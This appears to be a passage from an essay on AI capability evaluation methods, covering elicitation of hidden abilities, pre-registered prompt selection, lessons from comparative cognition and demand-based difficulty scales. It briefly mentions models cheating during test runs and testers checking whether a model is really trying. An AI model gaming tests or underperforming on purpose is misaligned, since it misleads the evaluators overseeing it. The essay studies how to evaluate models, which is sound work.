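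Failures can still limit the share of forms that might work, if the tester samples forms at random. When n forms all fail, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the forms in that family would work, so 100 failures give a limit of 3%. Even if only 1% of the forms work, an attacker who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and he may use a better search method. The limit also applies only to the family she sampled from, so it may not hold for tools built later. She can properly report only that she had no success with the methods and amount of effort she used.

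Testers can also look for a hidden capability by training the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model succeeds after very little extra training, it probably had the ability already, and that the computing power required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The inference weakens with more training, because the tester may be teaching the model something new.

Testing a task only in its most favourable form can also exaggerate the danger. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what people can do with it, such as whether inexperienced programmers can use it to create malware. If a prompt works only because a specialist has put her own knowledge into it, its success is good evidence of what she can do with the model, but much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

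### Fixing the rule for choosing a form

A tester who is looking for the best form needs to experiment, but she can still commit in advance to a rule for choosing it. For example, she might decide to write 20 prompts for each model, try them all on 100 practice questions, keep the best one, and use it once on 400 new questions. She doesn't know beforehand which prompt will do best, and different models may end up with different prompts, but she can't change the procedure to suit the results.

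Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly with any of 20 prompts. On 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores will average about 69%. If an evaluator publishes that score, about nine points of it will be due to luck, and the winning prompt will score about 60% on 400 new questions. The effect of luck would be smaller, but still present, if the same questions were hard under every prompt. In a study of rewritten problems, choosing the best version afterwards raised the score far more than following a rule fixed in advance.

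Besides the prompt, the rule should cover how many attempts and which tools a model gets, and how the marker treats refusals, cheating and answers in an unexpected format. Without METR's standard rule for cheating runs, for example, a tester could have picked whichever of GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons she liked. Harding and Sharadin also want testers to decide in advance how to check whether a model is really trying, because otherwise they may be tempted to decide after a failure that it wasn't.

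Researchers in medicine and psychology often pre-register a study by recording their plan before they see any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. A tester can still pre-register a misleading notation, and pre-registration only lets readers see that she chose it before the results came in.

Pre-registration is also less suited to the search for a dangerous capability. If a tester thinks of a promising new attack halfway through, she should try it even if the plan doesn't include it. A success still counts if she labels it as an addition and repeats it on new tasks. She needs the fixed rule mainly for success rates and comparisons between models, which hindsight distorts most.

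Public bodies have begun to write guidance on these choices. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a document for third-party evaluators that builds on that draft and adds guidance on elicitation. Under this guidance, evaluators work through their objectives before they select any tests. That order makes sense for the representation too, because a tester has no basis for choosing one until she has decided which claim she wants to support.

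Companies have a reason to favour the interface that suits their own models, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize avoided choosing between the two policies by publishing both results, and readers can use whichever figure fits their question.

### What cognitive scientists recommend

Psychologists who study babies and animals have long experience of choosing a test form for subjects who can't read the instructions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, draws on it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. She offers six principles for testers:

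1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt your own hypotheses as well as other people's, and run control experiments.
3. Invent new variations of the test items.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a performance.
5. Consider competence as well as performance.
6. Analyse the failures, and welcome negative results.

Her example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A commission declared his abilities genuine in 1904. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed. A prompt can also give away an answer unintentionally, as the checkmate symbols in the lists of chess moves did. A tester can look for this in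 the same way, by removing one possible clue at a time.

Testing a model on new variations of a task shows whether its ability depends on one familiar form. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rewrote the puzzles with an alphabet in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but testers can use the same method on new ones.

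Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles each based on one idea, such as inside and outside, and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the output grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. One of Gemini's rules depended on the numerical values of the digits that stood for the colours, which someone looking at the coloured grid could not see. Stated rules are only a rough guide to what a model did, but here they nearly always matched the grids the models produced. They are useful evidence of which representation a model adopted, which the accuracy score alone does not show.

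Some models stated the right rule when given pictures instead of digits but produced the wrong grid, because they misjudged its dimensions. An accuracy score could therefore overstate a model's ability with one form of the puzzle and understate it with another.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn of the same two errors and illustrate undue harshness with research on dogs. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to look behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the dogs were following the container, and dogs passed other tests of the same ability.

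Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models that fail at sums such as 100100100 + 999999. A model receives common groups of digits as single tokens, so the digits it has to add may not line up, and models do much better when researchers reduce this problem. Both examples support adapting the form of a test to the subject. But the dog researchers had to show that their new tests measured the same ability, and a tester who changes the notation for a model has to show this too.

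### Rating questions by what they demand

Another approach is to describe the questions more carefully, so that a score depends less on which ones a benchmark contains. Burden argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will perform later, and that a percentage on a test is a poor guide unless one knows how hard the test was. If a program solves 80% of a set of mazes, adding larger mazes will change that percentage but not the size of the largest maze the program can reliably solve.

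Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied this idea to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject and understanding other minds. A language model used the rubrics to rate the questions from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. They then estimated each tested model's ability on every scale from its successes and failures at each level.

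In their example of how to use these profiles, a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. For the 15 models in their study, a predictor trained on the demand ratings forecast success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

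Two of the 18 scales measure things that make a question harder or easier without changing the thinking it requires. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is how much work the question piles together. More people will fail an exercise of ten easy additions than a single addition if all ten must be correct, even though each is equally easy. Asking for the complete list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, from 0 for an answer that the question gives away to 100 for a good open-ended question.

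These ratings can only partly separate the effects of a task's form from the ability under test. A rubric that gives Monster Change and the Tower of Hanoi the same ratings doesn't account for the extra time people need for Monster Change, while one that gives them different ratings is rating the story as well as the puzzle. The demands also depend on the solver's method. Number scrabble, for example, requires little arithmetic from someone who has drawn the magic square. A rating based on one method may be wrong for a model that uses another.

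In the supplement to the version *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues also criticise charts that label benchmark percentages as "capabilities". They argue that a score should be called a capability only if the evaluation accounts for the questions' difficulty or demands.

### Tests made for people

Testers often give models existing psychological tests of memory, reasoning and social understanding. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) object that a test can work well for children and badly for a language model. For example, models' training text probably includes the well-known false-belief story about a moved object, along with the answer. Researchers devised this test to find the age at which children reach a particular stage, and it covers only a small part of what psychologists call understanding other minds. A review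 that Ying and colleagues cite found 220 tasks and measures for that ability.

People sometimes disagree with a benchmark's official answers. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 participants, who agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was labeled "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, so a model that answered as most people do would have been marked wrong.

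Ying and colleagues restrict their advice to tests of whether a model thinks or behaves in a *human-like* way. A model can reach human level in mathematics by methods that no person uses, which is fine for a tester who only wants correct proofs. But if she wants to simulate how people respond to a survey, it matters a great deal whether the model also reproduces people's mistakes and doubts.

They also separate two reasons why people disagree about an answer. Sometimes the evidence is unclear, as in a blurred photograph, and sometimes people understand the question differently and so solve different problems. A tester can tell which by having some participants explain the question in their own words before they answer it. She can ask a model to do the same in a separate session. If people's explanations differ, she should fix the question before using it to compare anyone.
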